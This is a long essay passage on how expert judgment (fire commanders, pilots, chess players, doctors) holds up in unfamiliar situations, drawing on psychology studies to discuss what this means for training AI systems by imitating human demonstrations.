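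A fire might be unfamiliar because it makes the meaning of "everybody" unclear. Commanders try to get everybody out, and in every house fire on record, that meant living human bodies. Suppose a burning skyscraper also contains a computer running an upload, a hypothetical copy of a human mind in software. Should the crew risk their lives to save it, and does the answer change if there is a backup in another city? Even a fire expert who could predict exactly when the computer would melt might not know.

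Armstrong makes the same point about the instruction "prevent human suffering". People know what it means in ordinary cases, but its meaning would be less clear for uploads, imperfect uploads and mixtures of humans and language models. An AI can't deal with this by dropping the concept, because the word "suffering" identifies what the AI is supposed to prevent. Biologists could drop vitalism, the theory that living things contain a special life force, because they could explain life better without it. If the AI replaced "suffering" with a more accurate account of particles and fields, it might predict people's behaviour better but have no remaining reason to help them.

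Narrowing the concept of happiness is also dangerous. Some people with amnesia cannot form new memories, and a psychologist might find it useful to give their kind of happiness a separate name. But if an AI's designers decided that these people lacked true happiness, the AI could freely sacrifice their happiness to its other goals.

People have given up some moral ideas, such as the code of honour that once obliged gentlemen to fight duels, because they judged that other things mattered more. They could not have reached that moral judgment through better predictions alone.

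People have also extended moral ideas successfully. One of Armstrong's favourite examples is the path from the American declaration that "all men are created equal" to votes for women. This example is awkward for teaching values by demonstration, because the path began with a stated principle. A system that imitated how the declaration's signers treated women would have learned to deny them the vote.

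Stuart Armstrong's *Beyond the human training distribution* distinguishes situations that are new only to an AI from those that are also new to people. He imagines an AI chief executive whose task is to maximise the value of a company's shares. The AI produces partly sentient teddy bears, grown in part from cloned human brain tissue. The government bans further production and the company closes. However, the shareholders own the only existing bears, which turn out to be excellent companions and make their owners popular.

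The AI unexpectedly gave the shareholders bears instead of a high share price, but people can assess that by comparing the value of the bears with the money lost. They have no such method for deciding whether it was right to create the bears. This question is also unfamiliar in the sense used by the psychologist Joshua Greene, for whom a moral problem is unfamiliar when people have too little evolutionary, cultural or personal experience with it. Armstrong thinks people could reach a sensible answer by comparing the bears with pets or servants, for example, but that the answer might depend on which comparison came to mind first. More feedback would help the AI judge the value of the bears, but might only give it more first reactions about whether creating them was right.

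### Where premise 2 holds

Premise 2 is weakest when only the stakes are higher. A building shows the same signs of collapse whether it holds four people or two hundred, so a commander who can read them in one case can read them in both. The premise also fails for rare disasters with familiar warning signs and for new actions that don't change the existing cues. For new combinations of cues, whether the premise holds depends on how strongly the cues interact.

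The premise is strongest when a cue's meaning has changed or when nobody has learned the decisive cue, as at Grenfell and the World Trade Center. But when concepts splinter, people may read every cue correctly and still not know what to do. More practice would not help, because they would have no agreed result to check their judgments against.

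## How experts perform when familiar patterns break

According to premise 3, people have no other capacity that reliably takes over when their learned cues fail. Airline pilots are good subjects for testing this because researchers can use a flight simulator to present the same emergency in familiar and unfamiliar forms and measure every control movement.

Many of the experiments use an aerodynamic stall, in which a wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. To recover, the pilot has to lower the nose, even if the aircraft is losing height. In 2009 the crew of Colgan Air Flight 3407 pulled back on the controls during a stall, overriding an automatic safety system, and the aircraft crashed in New York State. *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity* cites the accident as an example of what can go wrong despite extensive simulator training.

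### Known emergencies in an unfamiliar form

Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested 18 active Boeing 747 pilots on three emergencies: a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground and an engine failure on take-off (*A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle*). *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) reports that all 18 responded correctly when the emergencies matched those they had practised in training. When the same emergencies came in ways they had not met before, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors.

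The pilots knew the right responses, because they had already given them, but they had difficulty recognising when a response applied. Geven said that pilots have to learn to recognise an emergency in its many forms, and that ordinary drills give them no chance to do so. However, the researchers did not report checking how surprised the pilots were. Some of the errors may have come from startle, a bodily reaction to something sudden or threatening, rather than from surprise, which is a mismatch between events and expectations.

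In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (2017), Landman, Groen and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of surprise. They briefed 20 airline pilots, who averaged about 7,000 flying hours, on the standard recovery procedure and had them practise it. Each pilot then met the same stall twice. In one test, the pilots knew that a stall would come as they passed a landmark. In the other, they believed that the experiment had moved on to sensory illusions, and the stall began while they were looking away to rate how sick they felt. Half the pilots took the surprise test first.

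| Part of the recovery procedure | Pilots who did it when warned (of 20) | Pilots who did it when surprised (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off the automatic throttle early | 11 | 6 |
| Put lowering the nose ahead of other steering | 16 | 6 |
| Lowered the nose enough, and for long enough | 10 | 5 |
| Adjusted the trim to help keep the nose down | 9 | 3 |

Fourteen pilots followed fewer parts of the procedure when surprised, and none followed more. They did not report significantly more anxiety, so stress is unlikely to be the main explanation. The distraction probably explains some of the delay in their first response, which came after about four seconds instead of two. Many pilots also missed steps when they knew what was coming, and Landman and colleagues accept that pilots who had fully mastered the procedure might have coped better with surprise.

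Schroeder, Bürki-Cohen and colleagues found something similar with 45 airline pilots in *An Evaluation of Several Stall Models for Commercial Transport Training*. The researchers explained the recovery procedure, then asked each pilot to fly an approach, supposedly to get used to the simulator. A violent tailwind then caused a stall. Only 10 pilots followed the procedure completely, and only 19 kept the nose down until the stall warning stopped. Some tried to recover by adding power while holding the nose where it was. They may have fallen back on a habit from an older procedure, which emphasised adding power to lose as little height as possible.

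After training, the average pilot in this study handled stalls well when the researchers had announced them. The pilots had practised by then, so surprise can't explain the whole difference.

These results only partly support premise 3. Pilots in both stall experiments performed worse, but all of them still had enough skill to regain control. One of Schroeder's pilots rolled the aircraft through 90 degrees before recovering.

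The results are more troubling for someone training a system on pilots' actions. A system that imitated the pilots in Landman's experiment would usually learn to prioritize lowering the nose if they had been warned of the stall, but usually not if the same stall had surprised them. Its designers would need to know what each pilot had been expecting. Keeping only the successful recoveries would not help, because all of them were successful.

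### Finding another frame

Landman and colleagues explain the effect of surprise using a 2007 account of sensemaking by Gary Klein and three colleagues. In this account, a person understands events through a frame, an organised idea of what is going on. The frame guides where they look and how they interpret each piece of information. If new information doesn't fit, they may explain it away, or question the frame and look for one that fits better. Changing frames is called reframing.

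The surprised pilots expected an illusion to come next. When the aircraft stalled instead, they had to give up that expectation before they could use the procedure they had practised. One pilot described having a different "mental image" of the task and having to switch. The warned pilots had made that switch before the stall began.

A commander at the skyscraper fire would start with the frame of a small fire in a sound building. Suppose a crew reports that a door several floors above the flames has jammed. Within that frame, it is just an old door that sticks. If the steel has lost its shielding, though, the jam may mean that the building's structure is bending. A second jammed door should make the commander more suspicious, but only if they consider the two reports together instead of explaining each one away separately.

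According to Landman and colleagues, a person who tries to reframe a situation may become confused, lose track of what is happening or adopt a new frame that is also wrong. Reframing is vulnerable to stress because it takes effort and often requires reasoning. People can fall back on it when recognition fails, but it may work worst in emergencies, when they need it most.

Adding procedures can help only up to a point. Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) argue in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events* that no set of "if this, then that" checklists can cover every state an increasingly complex aircraft can be in.

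Alternatively, crews can learn a procedure to start before they know what is wrong. The Flight Safety Foundation describes an experiment in which some crews learned such a procedure from a briefing and an hour in the simulator. They brought the nose to the horizon, set the power to 80 per cent and levelled the wings before they analysed the problem and decided what to do.

This works in an aircraft because pilots can usually think safely while flying steadily. The commander at a burning tower may have no equivalent. Pulling the crews out would protect them while the commander investigated, but would leave two hundred people above the fire.

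### Chess, bridge and tax law

Games allow researchers to alter a familiar pattern more precisely. Adriaan de Groot, a Dutch psychologist, showed chess players a position for a few seconds and asked them to reconstruct it. Stronger players remembered much more. William Chase and Herbert Simon repeated the test in 1973 with the pieces placed at random, and found that the stronger player had no advantage. Many people concluded that expertise disappears completely without familiar patterns.

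That conclusion was too strong. In 1996, Fernand Gobet and Simon reviewed later experiments and found that strong players usually remember random positions a little better than weak players do, probably because even a random arrangement contains a few small groups of pieces that an expert knows. The advantage is much larger for positions from real games. The experiments tested memory rather than the choice of a move, but they suggest that expertise fades gradually as familiar patterns become rarer.

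Chess experts can perform worse outside the openings they specialise in. In *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving* (2009), expert players solved problems from their own openings and from others. In their own openings, they performed about as well as players whose general skill was one standard deviation higher (a standard deviation measures how widely players' skill is spread). They also considered fewer possibilities and looked further ahead in these positions than in unfamiliar ones. A designer who recorded which options an expert considered might therefore be able to detect when the expert had left familiar territory, which would be hard to do from the chosen moves alone.

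A familiar pattern can also keep people from seeing a different solution. The psychologist Abraham Luchins demonstrated this in 1942 with puzzles about measuring water with jugs. In *Inflexibility of Experts*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet describe how people first solved five puzzles that could all be solved by the same long method. Over 80 per cent then used it again on puzzles that also had a much shorter solution. On a puzzle that only the short method could solve, 64 per cent failed, compared with 5 per cent of people who had not done the first five.

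The people in that experiment had only a few minutes of experience, but the psychologist Pertti Saariluoma found the same effect in chess players. He gave six players problems with a familiar solution and a better but less familiar one. They chose the better solution only 11 per cent of the time and the familiar one 67 per cent of the time. For a matched group of six, he moved one piece so that the familiar solution no longer worked, and they found the better one 69 per cent of the time. The familiar solution had kept players from finding a better one that they were skilled enough to find.

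Bilalić and colleagues measured this effect in stronger players. When a familiar solution was available, experts solved the problems about as well as players three standard deviations below them normally would, but the strongest players were the least susceptible. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* proposes that a person's first idea directs their attention to information relevant to it, so they ignore the alternatives, which saves time if the idea is right.

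People seldom notice this kind of error because the familiar solution usually works. A chess player who wins in five moves has no reason to suspect that three would have been enough. A commander who puts out a fire by the usual method may likewise have no reason to suspect that a better one existed. A system trained to copy successful decisions would then learn the usual method, even where the commander could have found a better one if the usual one had been unavailable.

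Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg instead had bridge players of different abilities play a modified version of the game against a computer. The experts had more trouble than the novices when the game's deeper structure changed, but less when its appearance changed. Frensch and Sternberg thought the experts' automatic habits interfered with playing by the new rules.

Bilalić and colleagues object that a game with new rules is a different game, in which a bridge expert is no longer an expert. This is a reasonable objection to the claim that experts are inflexible in their own field, but it does not help a designer much, because laws, buildings and equipment also change after people have become expert in them. It matters more to a designer that the bridge experts still beat the novices at the modified game, because this means they were still the better people to learn from, even though they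 had lost more of their skill.

Experts are not always the best people to learn from. *Expertise as mental set* describes an experiment on accountants who had just read about a new tax law that ruled out certain standard business deductions. The experienced accountants were less likely than novices to apply the law correctly, so an AI designer would have done better to use the novices' demonstrations in this case.

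The difference may depend on how much of the old skill is still useful. A bridge player under new rules still has to remember cards and work out who holds what. In the tax problem, the new law had excluded the standard deduction, so the experts' first idea was wrong.

### Practising the unexpected

If experts cope badly because they have practised each emergency in only one form, more varied practice should help. Dutch researchers tested this with 20 airline pilots in a simulated twin-propeller light aircraft, a type most of them hardly knew. Each pilot flew 14 practice runs, with about half an hour of flying in total. In each run, either an engine or the rudder failed.

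Ten of the pilots had predictable practice. The researchers told them what would fail and how to respond, and grouped similar runs together. The other ten had varied practice, in which the wind, the timing and the side of the failure changed, and different kinds of failure alternated. These pilots learned what the problem was only after their first attempt at it.

All the pilots then took off from a different airport. One engine gradually lost more than half its power, and the rudder later lost most of its effect. The pilots had practised these two kinds of failure separately, but never together, and they had not practised landing with either.

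The landing was difficult because the failures interacted. When one engine pulls harder than the other, the aircraft turns and rolls towards the weaker side. The pilot can oppose this with the rudder and with the ailerons, the hinged surfaces on the wings, but both lose their effect as the aircraft slows down, which it has to do to land. Adding power on the good engine to counter the falling speed makes the imbalance worse. The pilot can instead approach faster than usual, or descend more steeply with little power.

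Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Of the other eight in that group, four came down somewhere else and four lost control in the air. Three pilots in the group responded to losing roll control by adding power, which made it worse.

The other measurements suggest that the pilots with varied practice understood the problem better. As they slowed to the critical speed, they used an average of 19 per cent of the good engine's power, compared with 56 per cent in the other group. They also spent more of the last part of the flight steadying the aircraft with different settings for the two engines, and they rated the events as easier to understand. However, they did not identify the failures significantly faster.

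This is the best evidence here against a strong reading of premise 3. The earlier formula for a house fire in a strong wind had an interaction term that experience of each danger alone could not determine. The pilots were in a similar position because they had experienced the two failures only separately. Most of those with varied practice still found a way to land, probably because they had learned how thrust, speed and steering affect one another and could use that knowledge to work out the interaction without having seen it.

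The experiment was small. The test came soon after the practice, so it provides no evidence about whether the benefit lasts. The researchers also moved three pilots between groups to balance experience, so the assignment was not fully random. Three pilots in the varied group lost control during practice, which may have taught them something the others missed, but the difference in landings remained significant when they were excluded.

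In another surprise test, the airspeed indicator began to read too low, a fault unrelated to uneven thrust. The two groups did not differ significantly in how quickly they identified the problem or how well they said they understood it. Varied practice had taught the pilots something about one kind of problem, but there was no sign that it had made them better at handling surprises in general.

Landman, Mol and colleagues later tested whether pilots should also experience how an emergency develops, in *Does deliberately going beyond alarms in stall recovery exercises lead to negative training?* They trained two groups of 20 airline pilots. One group flew into each stall and experienced the successive warnings before recovering. The other started from a paused simulation in which the aircraft was already at or near a stall. In a surprise stall afterwards, the two groups reacted about equally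 fast, although some instructors had worried that the first method would teach pilots to ignore alarms. The pilots who had experienced the build-up lowered the nose less violently than in their own first test. They were also somewhat better at telling stalls from false alarms, though that difference fell just short of statistical significance, and they felt more time pressure.

The result is mixed, but it suggests that records of an emergency should start well before it begins. A system trained only on what a commander did once a floor was sagging cannot learn which signs came first.

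### Knowing why a procedure works

In 1986, the psychologists Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki distinguished routine experts, who solve standard problems quickly and accurately, from adaptive experts, who also understand why their procedures work and can therefore change them when the situation changes. Two cooks may make the same sauce equally well from a recipe, but if an ingredient is missing, the one who knows what it does is more likely to find a substitute.

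Hatano and Inagaki thought that people develop adaptive expertise when conditions vary, when they can experiment without mistakes having serious consequences, and when those around them value understanding as well as quick results. Real fires vary, but commanders can rarely experiment safely at them, because trying an unusual tactic to see what happens may kill someone. Pilots can experiment safely in a simulator, where they can start again after losing control.

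The officer who rescued a woman with a ladder belt acted as an adaptive expert, but he did not foresee that the belt would fit loosely. His case illustrates that an adaptive expert's causal model can be good enough to plan with and still leave out something important.

Causal understanding can matter more than years on the job. In 2002, Susan Barnett and Barbara Koslowski gave unfamiliar problems about restaurants to restaurant managers and to business consultants who did not specialise in restaurants. The managers knew far more about running a restaurant day to day, but the consultants gave better answers and reasoned more from general principles. Barnett and Koslowski linked this to the wide variety of businesses consultants work with.

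Something other than variety may explain the result. Consultants and managers differ in other ways, such as their education and the kinds of people who choose each career. Analysing a business from a description is also much closer to a consultant's normal work than to a manager's, so the managers might have done better in the restaurant itself. The comparison is weaker evidence than the Dutch flight experiment, in which the researchers decided who received varied practice. But the two results agree, and they come from very different kinds of work.

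Other experiments test whether experts do better when researchers tell them to reason instead of responding quickly. This is a separate question, because slow reasoning will not much help people who have no useful knowledge to reason from.

### Whose demonstrations to collect

Designers usually want demonstrations from people with long experience and a smooth record. This is sensible for ordinary cases but less so for unfamiliar ones, because a smooth record may mean only that the person's cases have been predictable. In the Dutch experiment, the pilots with predictable practice identified failures faster during that practice because they knew what was coming. A designer who chose demonstrators by that speed would have preferred the group that later crashed or missed the runway.

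A better method would be to give possible demonstrators a simulated problem that is partly new and see who copes. The problem should involve the same causes as the situations the system may face, since the pilots' advantage did not extend to the faulty airspeed indicator. Someone who has adapted well to unusual weather may be no better than others at dealing with damaged steel.

The choice of cases matters as well as the choice of people. If designers already knew *a* and *b*, the separate effects of opening a house and of a strong wind, a single fire with both would give them an estimate of the interaction:

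c = observed danger − a − b

They would need several such fires in practice, because real observations are noisy. Varied cases can help reward inference too.

Designers can't collect demonstrations of every combination of features, however. Ten features that may each be present or absent give 45 pairs, 120 groups of three, and 1,024 combinations in all. Twenty features give more than a million. Varied demonstrations can cover the most dangerous pairs, but for the rest, either the demonstrators or the system will need some understanding of how the features work together.

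For the skyscraper, this suggests collecting demonstrations from simulated fires in many types of building, including some in which the obvious cues mislead. The designers should not always warn the commanders that something unusual is coming, or the records will only show how people act when they already expect it. They should also keep the commanders' requests for information, changes of plan and withdrawn orders. An imitator trained only on final orders might learn what a commander did after discovering that the steel was bare, but not how to discover it.

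The designers should also learn from people other than commanders. A structural engineer who has investigated many damaged buildings, even one who has never led a crew, might recognize what two jammed doors mean sooner than someone who has fought house fires for twenty years. The designers could learn from the engineer how the tower will behave. But that knowledge would not make the engineer's choices a better guide than the commander's to how much danger a crew should accept to reach the people above the fire.

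## Intuition and analysis compared

According to premise 3, the commander at the skyscraper would not reliably do better by trying to work out what the fire is doing to the steel instead of relying on recognition. Researchers have tested how much explicit reasoning adds to expert judgment, usually by having people judge similar cases quickly and slowly.

### The cognitive continuum

The psychologist Kenneth Hammond thought that many earlier comparisons were unfair to intuition. Researchers had compared people's quick judgments with the output of a formal rule, such as a theorem of probability, after supplying the rule with all the correct information. Intuition could at best match the rule. But people who do their own analysis may choose the wrong rule, start from false information or make arithmetic mistakes. In *The Relative Efficacy of Intuitive and Analytical Cognition* (1984), Hammond,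 Hamm and colleagues therefore compared experts' intuition with the same experts' analysis.

Hammond's cognitive continuum theory places intuition and analysis at two ends of a scale. He called the mixture in between quasi-rationality, or common sense. At the intuitive end, people judge quickly by roughly averaging many cues, with little awareness of how they do it. They are inconsistent, but their errors are mostly moderate. At the analytic end, people slowly and consistently apply a principle that suits the task. They are usually very accurate but occasionally make a huge error. People trust their answer more than their method when they use intuition, and the reverse when they use analysis.

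Tasks lie on a similar scale. A task encourages intuition if it presents many overlapping cues at once and people have to judge them by eye. It encourages analysis if there are only a few cues, instruments have measured them, and people know a rule for combining them. Hammond predicted that people would shift toward intuition or analysis to suit the task, and would judge best when their way of thinking matched it.

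*Direct comparison of the efficacy of intuitive and analytical cognition* (1987) reports a test of this in which 21 highway engineers each spent about 20 hours judging 40 stretches of rural road in Colorado. They judged how attractive each road was, how safe it was and how many vehicles an hour it could carry. For each task, they first judged the roads from film, then from bar graphs of the roads' features, and finally by devising a formula. No accepted method exists for calculating a road's beauty. Engineers broadly agree on which features affect safety but have no standard formula for it, whereas a manual explains how to calculate capacity. The researchers checked the engineers' answers on attractiveness against the ratings of 91 citizens, on safety against seven years of accident rates, and on capacity against the manual's procedure.

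On capacity, 11 of 20 engineers did better with the film or the bar graphs than with their own formula, as did 11 of 21 on safety but only 3 of 21 on attractiveness. Hammond and colleagues concluded that analysis does not set an upper limit on what intuition can achieve. However, this count favours intuition because it compares each formula with two other methods. If all three methods had been equally good, at least one of the other two would have beaten the formula about two-thirds of the time. The formulas did slightly better than that on capacity and safety, but the engineers always wrote them last and may have learned from judging the same roads twice before.

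The formulas also produced the worst failures. One engineer meant to give the less important safety features a weight of 0.08 but wrote 0.8. His average error was 44, on a scale he had intended to run from 0 to 32. Another put an extra minus sign in his capacity formula, so its answers tended to fall as the true capacity rose (a correlation of −0.57). When the researchers corrected this and one smaller slip, the correlation rose to 0.88, and he went from the worst engineer at this task to the best. Slips reduced accuracy most in the capacity task, which was supposed to suit analysis best.

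Engineers did somewhat better when their way of thinking matched the task, but the relationship was weak. The main exception was attractiveness, where 18 of the 21 engineers were most accurate with a formula. They had never tried to calculate beauty, and most just added up the good features. The citizens seem to have done much the same by eye, so the formulas fitted their ratings well, and a formula always gives the same answer for the same features. The engineers were lucky that addition suited this task. Adding up the separate dangers of an open house and a strong wind would miss the deadly interaction between them.

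### First moves in chess

In 2012, Jerad Moxley and colleagues gave chess players five minutes to find the best move in a position while thinking aloud. *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* (Vidulich and Tsang, 2026) summarises the results. The stronger players had an average rating of 2,194 and the weaker ones 1,836, on a scale where beginners score below 1,000 and grandmasters above 2,500. A computer program assessed the first move each player mentioned and the move they finally chose.

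In easy positions, the stronger players kept their first move 73 per cent of the time and the weaker players 50 per cent, so the stronger players were better at knowing the answer immediately. In difficult positions, the figures fell to 22 and 25 per cent. Further thought led both groups to better moves on average than their first ones, especially in difficult positions.

*Intuition in chess* objects that players in such experiments usually study the position for a couple of minutes before suggesting a move. If so, the first move they mention already reflects some analysis, and Moxley and colleagues compared a little deliberation with more.

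Vidulich and Tsang avoided this problem by studying 20 grandmasters who had played both standard games, averaging three minutes per move, and blitz games, with 7.5 seconds. They counted any move worse than the computer's choice as a blunder. In blitz, blunders rose from 20 to 27 per cent of moves and their average size from about one pawn to about one and a half, which shows that even some of the best players in the world do not rely on recognition alone.

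Slow decisions are not necessarily better than fast ones. In *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions*, Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2026) analysed more than 215,000 moves by professionals and found that the longer a player took, the less likely they were to find the best move. In games with the most generous time limits, each extra minute was associated with a fall of about two percentage points in that likelihood. Sunde and colleagues suggest that players think longest about the positions they find hardest. Players might have done even worse in those positions if they had moved at once.

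Vidulich and Tsang found a similar pattern in world championship games. Moves made in under a minute included fewer blunders than slower moves, but the blunders were larger. Among Hammond's engineers, however, the rare enormous errors came from analysis. Designers therefore cannot assume that either intuition or analysis is the safe choice when a single large error would be a disaster.

Chess is also unusually favourable to analysis, because the rules specify exactly what every move does to the board. A commander thinking ahead can only roughly predict how a damaged tower will behave.

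### Telling doctors to slow down

Doctors work with less certain knowledge. In *The etiology of diagnostic errors*, Norman, Sherbino and colleagues (2014) tested second-year residents (doctors in specialist training) at three Canadian medical schools. They told some to diagnose written cases as quickly as possible and others to be careful, thorough and reflective. The careful residents spent 30 per cent more time on each case but were no more accurate. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes similar results from other trials, including one with cases designed to mislead.

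Sílvia Mamede and colleagues instead gave doctors a procedure called deliberate reflection. As *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* explains, the doctor first gives a diagnosis, then lists the findings that support it, the findings that count against it, and the expected findings that are missing. The doctor then proposes other diagnoses and does the same for each.

Mamede and colleagues tested the procedure in *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (2010). Second-year residents tended to misdiagnose cases that resembled a different disease they had recently dealt with. Reviewing the cases with deliberate reflection improved both their accuracy and that of first-year residents. In a related experiment, 38 residents read a Wikipedia article about a disease and diagnosed cases six hours later. *Exposure to Media Information About a Disease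 Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose* reports that they scored an average of 0.56 out of 1 on cases that looked like the disease they had read about, compared with 0.70 on similar cases when they had not read the matching article.

Some of the improvement in the 2010 experiment may have come from looking at the cases twice. The procedure also plausibly works better than telling doctors to be careful, because it tells them what to look for. A doctor who is only told to take more time may spend it collecting further support for the first diagnosis.

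*Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* found that students who used a short or long version of guided reflection were no more accurate than students who gave their first impression. Earlier studies had found benefits, particularly in complex cases. The researchers suggest that students may reason analytically even when asked for a first impression, because they have not yet learned many patterns. By contrast, *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* found that students diagnosed skin diseases considerably better after reflection, although their confidence did not become a better guide to whether they were right.

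The original error is also hard to reproduce deliberately. *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* describes an attempt to mislead 117 residents using Mamede's method, but the attempt had no significant effect. The residents averaged 115 seconds on correct diagnoses and 129 seconds on incorrect ones, which resembles the pattern in chess.

The results may be mixed partly because cases can be difficult for different reasons. A doctor who knows about the right disease but has settled on another can correct the mistake by looking for contrary evidence, but if the doctor doesn't know about the disease, reflecting on the case won't supply that knowledge. Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues, in *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, accordingly emphasise the role of knowledge in diagnosis. In the tower, listing what doesn't fit a small local fire might help a commander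 who has learned what heat does to bare steel, but one who hasn't might write the same list without knowing what it means.

### Formulas and the broken leg

Statistical formulas are a more extreme alternative to intuition, because they remove the expert from the final judgment. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared predictions by professionals, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple formulas. The formulas used only some of the information the professionals had, but were more accurate in almost every study.

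In 2000, William Grove and colleagues published a much larger review of 136 studies, most of them from clinical psychology and medicine. Kahneman and Klein report that formulas did better than professionals in 63 of the studies, equally well in 65 and worse in 8. Formulas had a large advantage in tasks such as predicting students' grades, suicide attempts and how long patients would stay in a psychiatric hospital.

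The formulas in these studies were often wrong too, but less often than the professionals. Kahneman and Klein explain that in such tasks each cue is only weakly related to the outcome. Statistical analysis can detect weak cues that people miss, and a formula then uses them the same way every time. Researchers who followed Meehl have not found clinicians missing a strong cue that a formula used, since people usually learn such cues from practice.

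A formula fitted to a person's judgments can be more accurate than the person, because it leaves out their inconsistency. Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from personality test scores whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, and fitted a formula to each clinician's judgments. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. This is a very simple form of behaviour cloning, with the clinicians as demonstrators.

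But somebody has to fit a formula to past cases. Kahneman and Klein list the conditions for using one, which include a body of similar cases and a low risk that changing circumstances will make it obsolete. The 136 studies therefore provide little evidence about unfamiliar situations. In the earlier lens model example, the ideal weights for visible flames and elapsed time in houses were in a ratio of 7 to 4. A formula with those weights would have an achievement of 0.8 there. In the tower, where only time matters, its G would be 4/√65, or about 0.5, and its achievement would halve to 0.4. That would still beat the commander's 0.14, but only because the formula happens to give more weight to time than he does.

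In a famous example from Meehl, a formula predicts with 90 per cent confidence that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. We then learn that he has just broken his leg. We should ignore the formula, even if its data include nobody with a broken leg, because we know that someone who has just broken a leg is unlikely to go out. Similarly, a person who knows that the skyscraper's steel is bare, and what fire does to bare steel, can reject a prediction based on house fires without having seen a tower collapse.

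Experts sometimes notice cues that no formula contains. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. Some of their cues had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. But the nurses had learned these recurring patterns by seeing many sick babies, whereas an expert may be encountering a fact like the broken leg for the first time.

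The evidence on exceptions is less favourable to experts. In a 1989 review, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who are free to override a formula find too many exceptions, so their wrong corrections outnumber their right ones. This can easily happen even when an expert spots most of the real exceptions. In an invented example, a formula makes a yes-or-no prediction in 1,000 cases, and in 20 of them a rare fact makes it wrong. An expert spots 15 of those 20, but also sees an exception in 5 per cent of the other 980 cases, or 49. If the formula was right in 80 per cent of those 49, the expert corrects about 25 predictions and spoils about 39. An expert who saw exceptions in only 1 per cent of the other cases would correct about 17 and spoil about 8.

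Before letting an expert override a formula, designers therefore need to know how often the expert raises false alarms, as well as how good the expert is at spotting real exceptions. They should probably give an override more weight if the expert can name a fact, such as missing heat shielding, and explain how it changes the outcome than if something just feels wrong.

### When reasoning helps

As general advice, the rule that people should use intuition in familiar cases and analysis in unfamiliar ones has several problems. Moxley's players did something like this, keeping their first move when the position was easy and thinking again when it was hard.

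People have to notice that a case is unfamiliar before they know to analyse it. The residents in Mamede's experiment made mistakes because the cases resembled ones they had seen. A commander who followed the rule at the tower would rely on intuition for the same reason. Deciding when to think is also partly intuitive. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* notes that competitive players train themselves to recognise the positions that deserve more time.

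Analysis also needs a sound causal model and correct inputs. Even with flawless reasoning, a commander who relied on the engineers' assurance that the World Trade Center could withstand an airliner could have kept crews inside too long.

Reasoning may also stay close to the first impression it starts from. Kahneman and Klein describe an anchoring experiment in which people first say whether the average German car costs more or less than some figure, and then estimate the average. If the figure is $100,000 for one group and $30,000 for another, the first group's estimates can be expected to be about $35,000 higher. Estimating an average is a deliberate process, but the high figure brings Mercedes and BMWs to mind and the low one brings Volkswagens, so people reason from a biased set of examples. A commander whose first thought was a small local fire might likewise remember only small local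 fires when thinking the problem through.

Time pressure adds to the difficulty, as the grandmasters' blitz games show. A commander has more than 7.5 seconds to decide, but must also direct crews and answer the radio while reasoning about the steel. People can keep only a few things in mind at once.

In *Intuition versus analysis*, the psychologist Jean Pretz reports results that contradict the rule even without time pressure. University students solved practical problems about college life. More experienced students did better with analysis, while newcomers did better with a holistic, intuitive approach. Results from everyday problems are weak evidence about burning towers, but they fit the medical results, since both suggest that people need some knowledge before analysis can help them.

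Premise 3 is therefore wrong if it means that people have nothing to use when recognition fails. They can reason, which sometimes corrects a mistaken first impression or shows that a formula no longer applies. But nobody has found a way to make people reason well just by telling them to try, and the premise requires a capacity that takes over reliably.

### Quick verdicts and reasoned ones as training material

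For familiar cases in which people have had good feedback, quick verdicts are usually adequate training data. The residents in Norman's study gained nothing from the extra 30 per cent of time, so designers who pay for demonstrations by the hour might do better to collect more cases or recruit more judges. The time a person took is more useful as a sign that they found the case hard than as a sign that their verdict is good.

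For unfamiliar cases, designers should ask people for a quick verdict, then a structured search for contrary evidence, then a final verdict, and record all three. If the verdicts differ, designers can see from the record what changed the person's mind. If they are the same, the person's reasons may only defend the first impression. One purpose of interview methods that draw out how people actually decided is to detect this.

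Other people can also check and repair written reasoning, which they can't do with only an answer. The engineer whose formula had an extra minus sign would have been a terrible teacher for a system that saw only his answers. But he had written down the formula and the researchers knew what he intended, so they could correct it and turn the worst set of capacity judgments into the best.

Written reasons can also separate what a demonstrator expects to happen from what they want. Suppose a commander sends a crew into the tower and records that the floors will hold for twenty minutes and that a small risk to the crew is acceptable to reach two hundred people. A structural engineer could correct the estimate to five minutes, and a system could then work out what the commander would have ordered had they known. The system could not tell from the order alone whether the commander had misjudged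 the steel or cared little about the crew. Whether the risk was acceptable is a moral question, and Greene argues that habit and explicit reasoning can also give different answers to moral questions.

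## Moral intuition in cases nobody has met

A fire commander who sends a crew into a burning tower may expect the floors to hold for twenty minutes, and he will soon find out whether he was right. He may also think that saving two hundred strangers is worth the danger to six firefighters. What happens afterwards can't settle whether that judgment was right, because the crew could die following a justified order or survive a reckless one.

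Moral judgments often lack the clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein say skilled intuition requires. This also makes premise 3 hard to test, because we would need to know which answers were correct to tell whether people have a capacity that reliably takes over when their moral habits fail. Researchers have instead studied how people acquire moral intuitions and whether changing only an irrelevant detail changes those intuitions.

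### Greene's argument from unfamiliar problems

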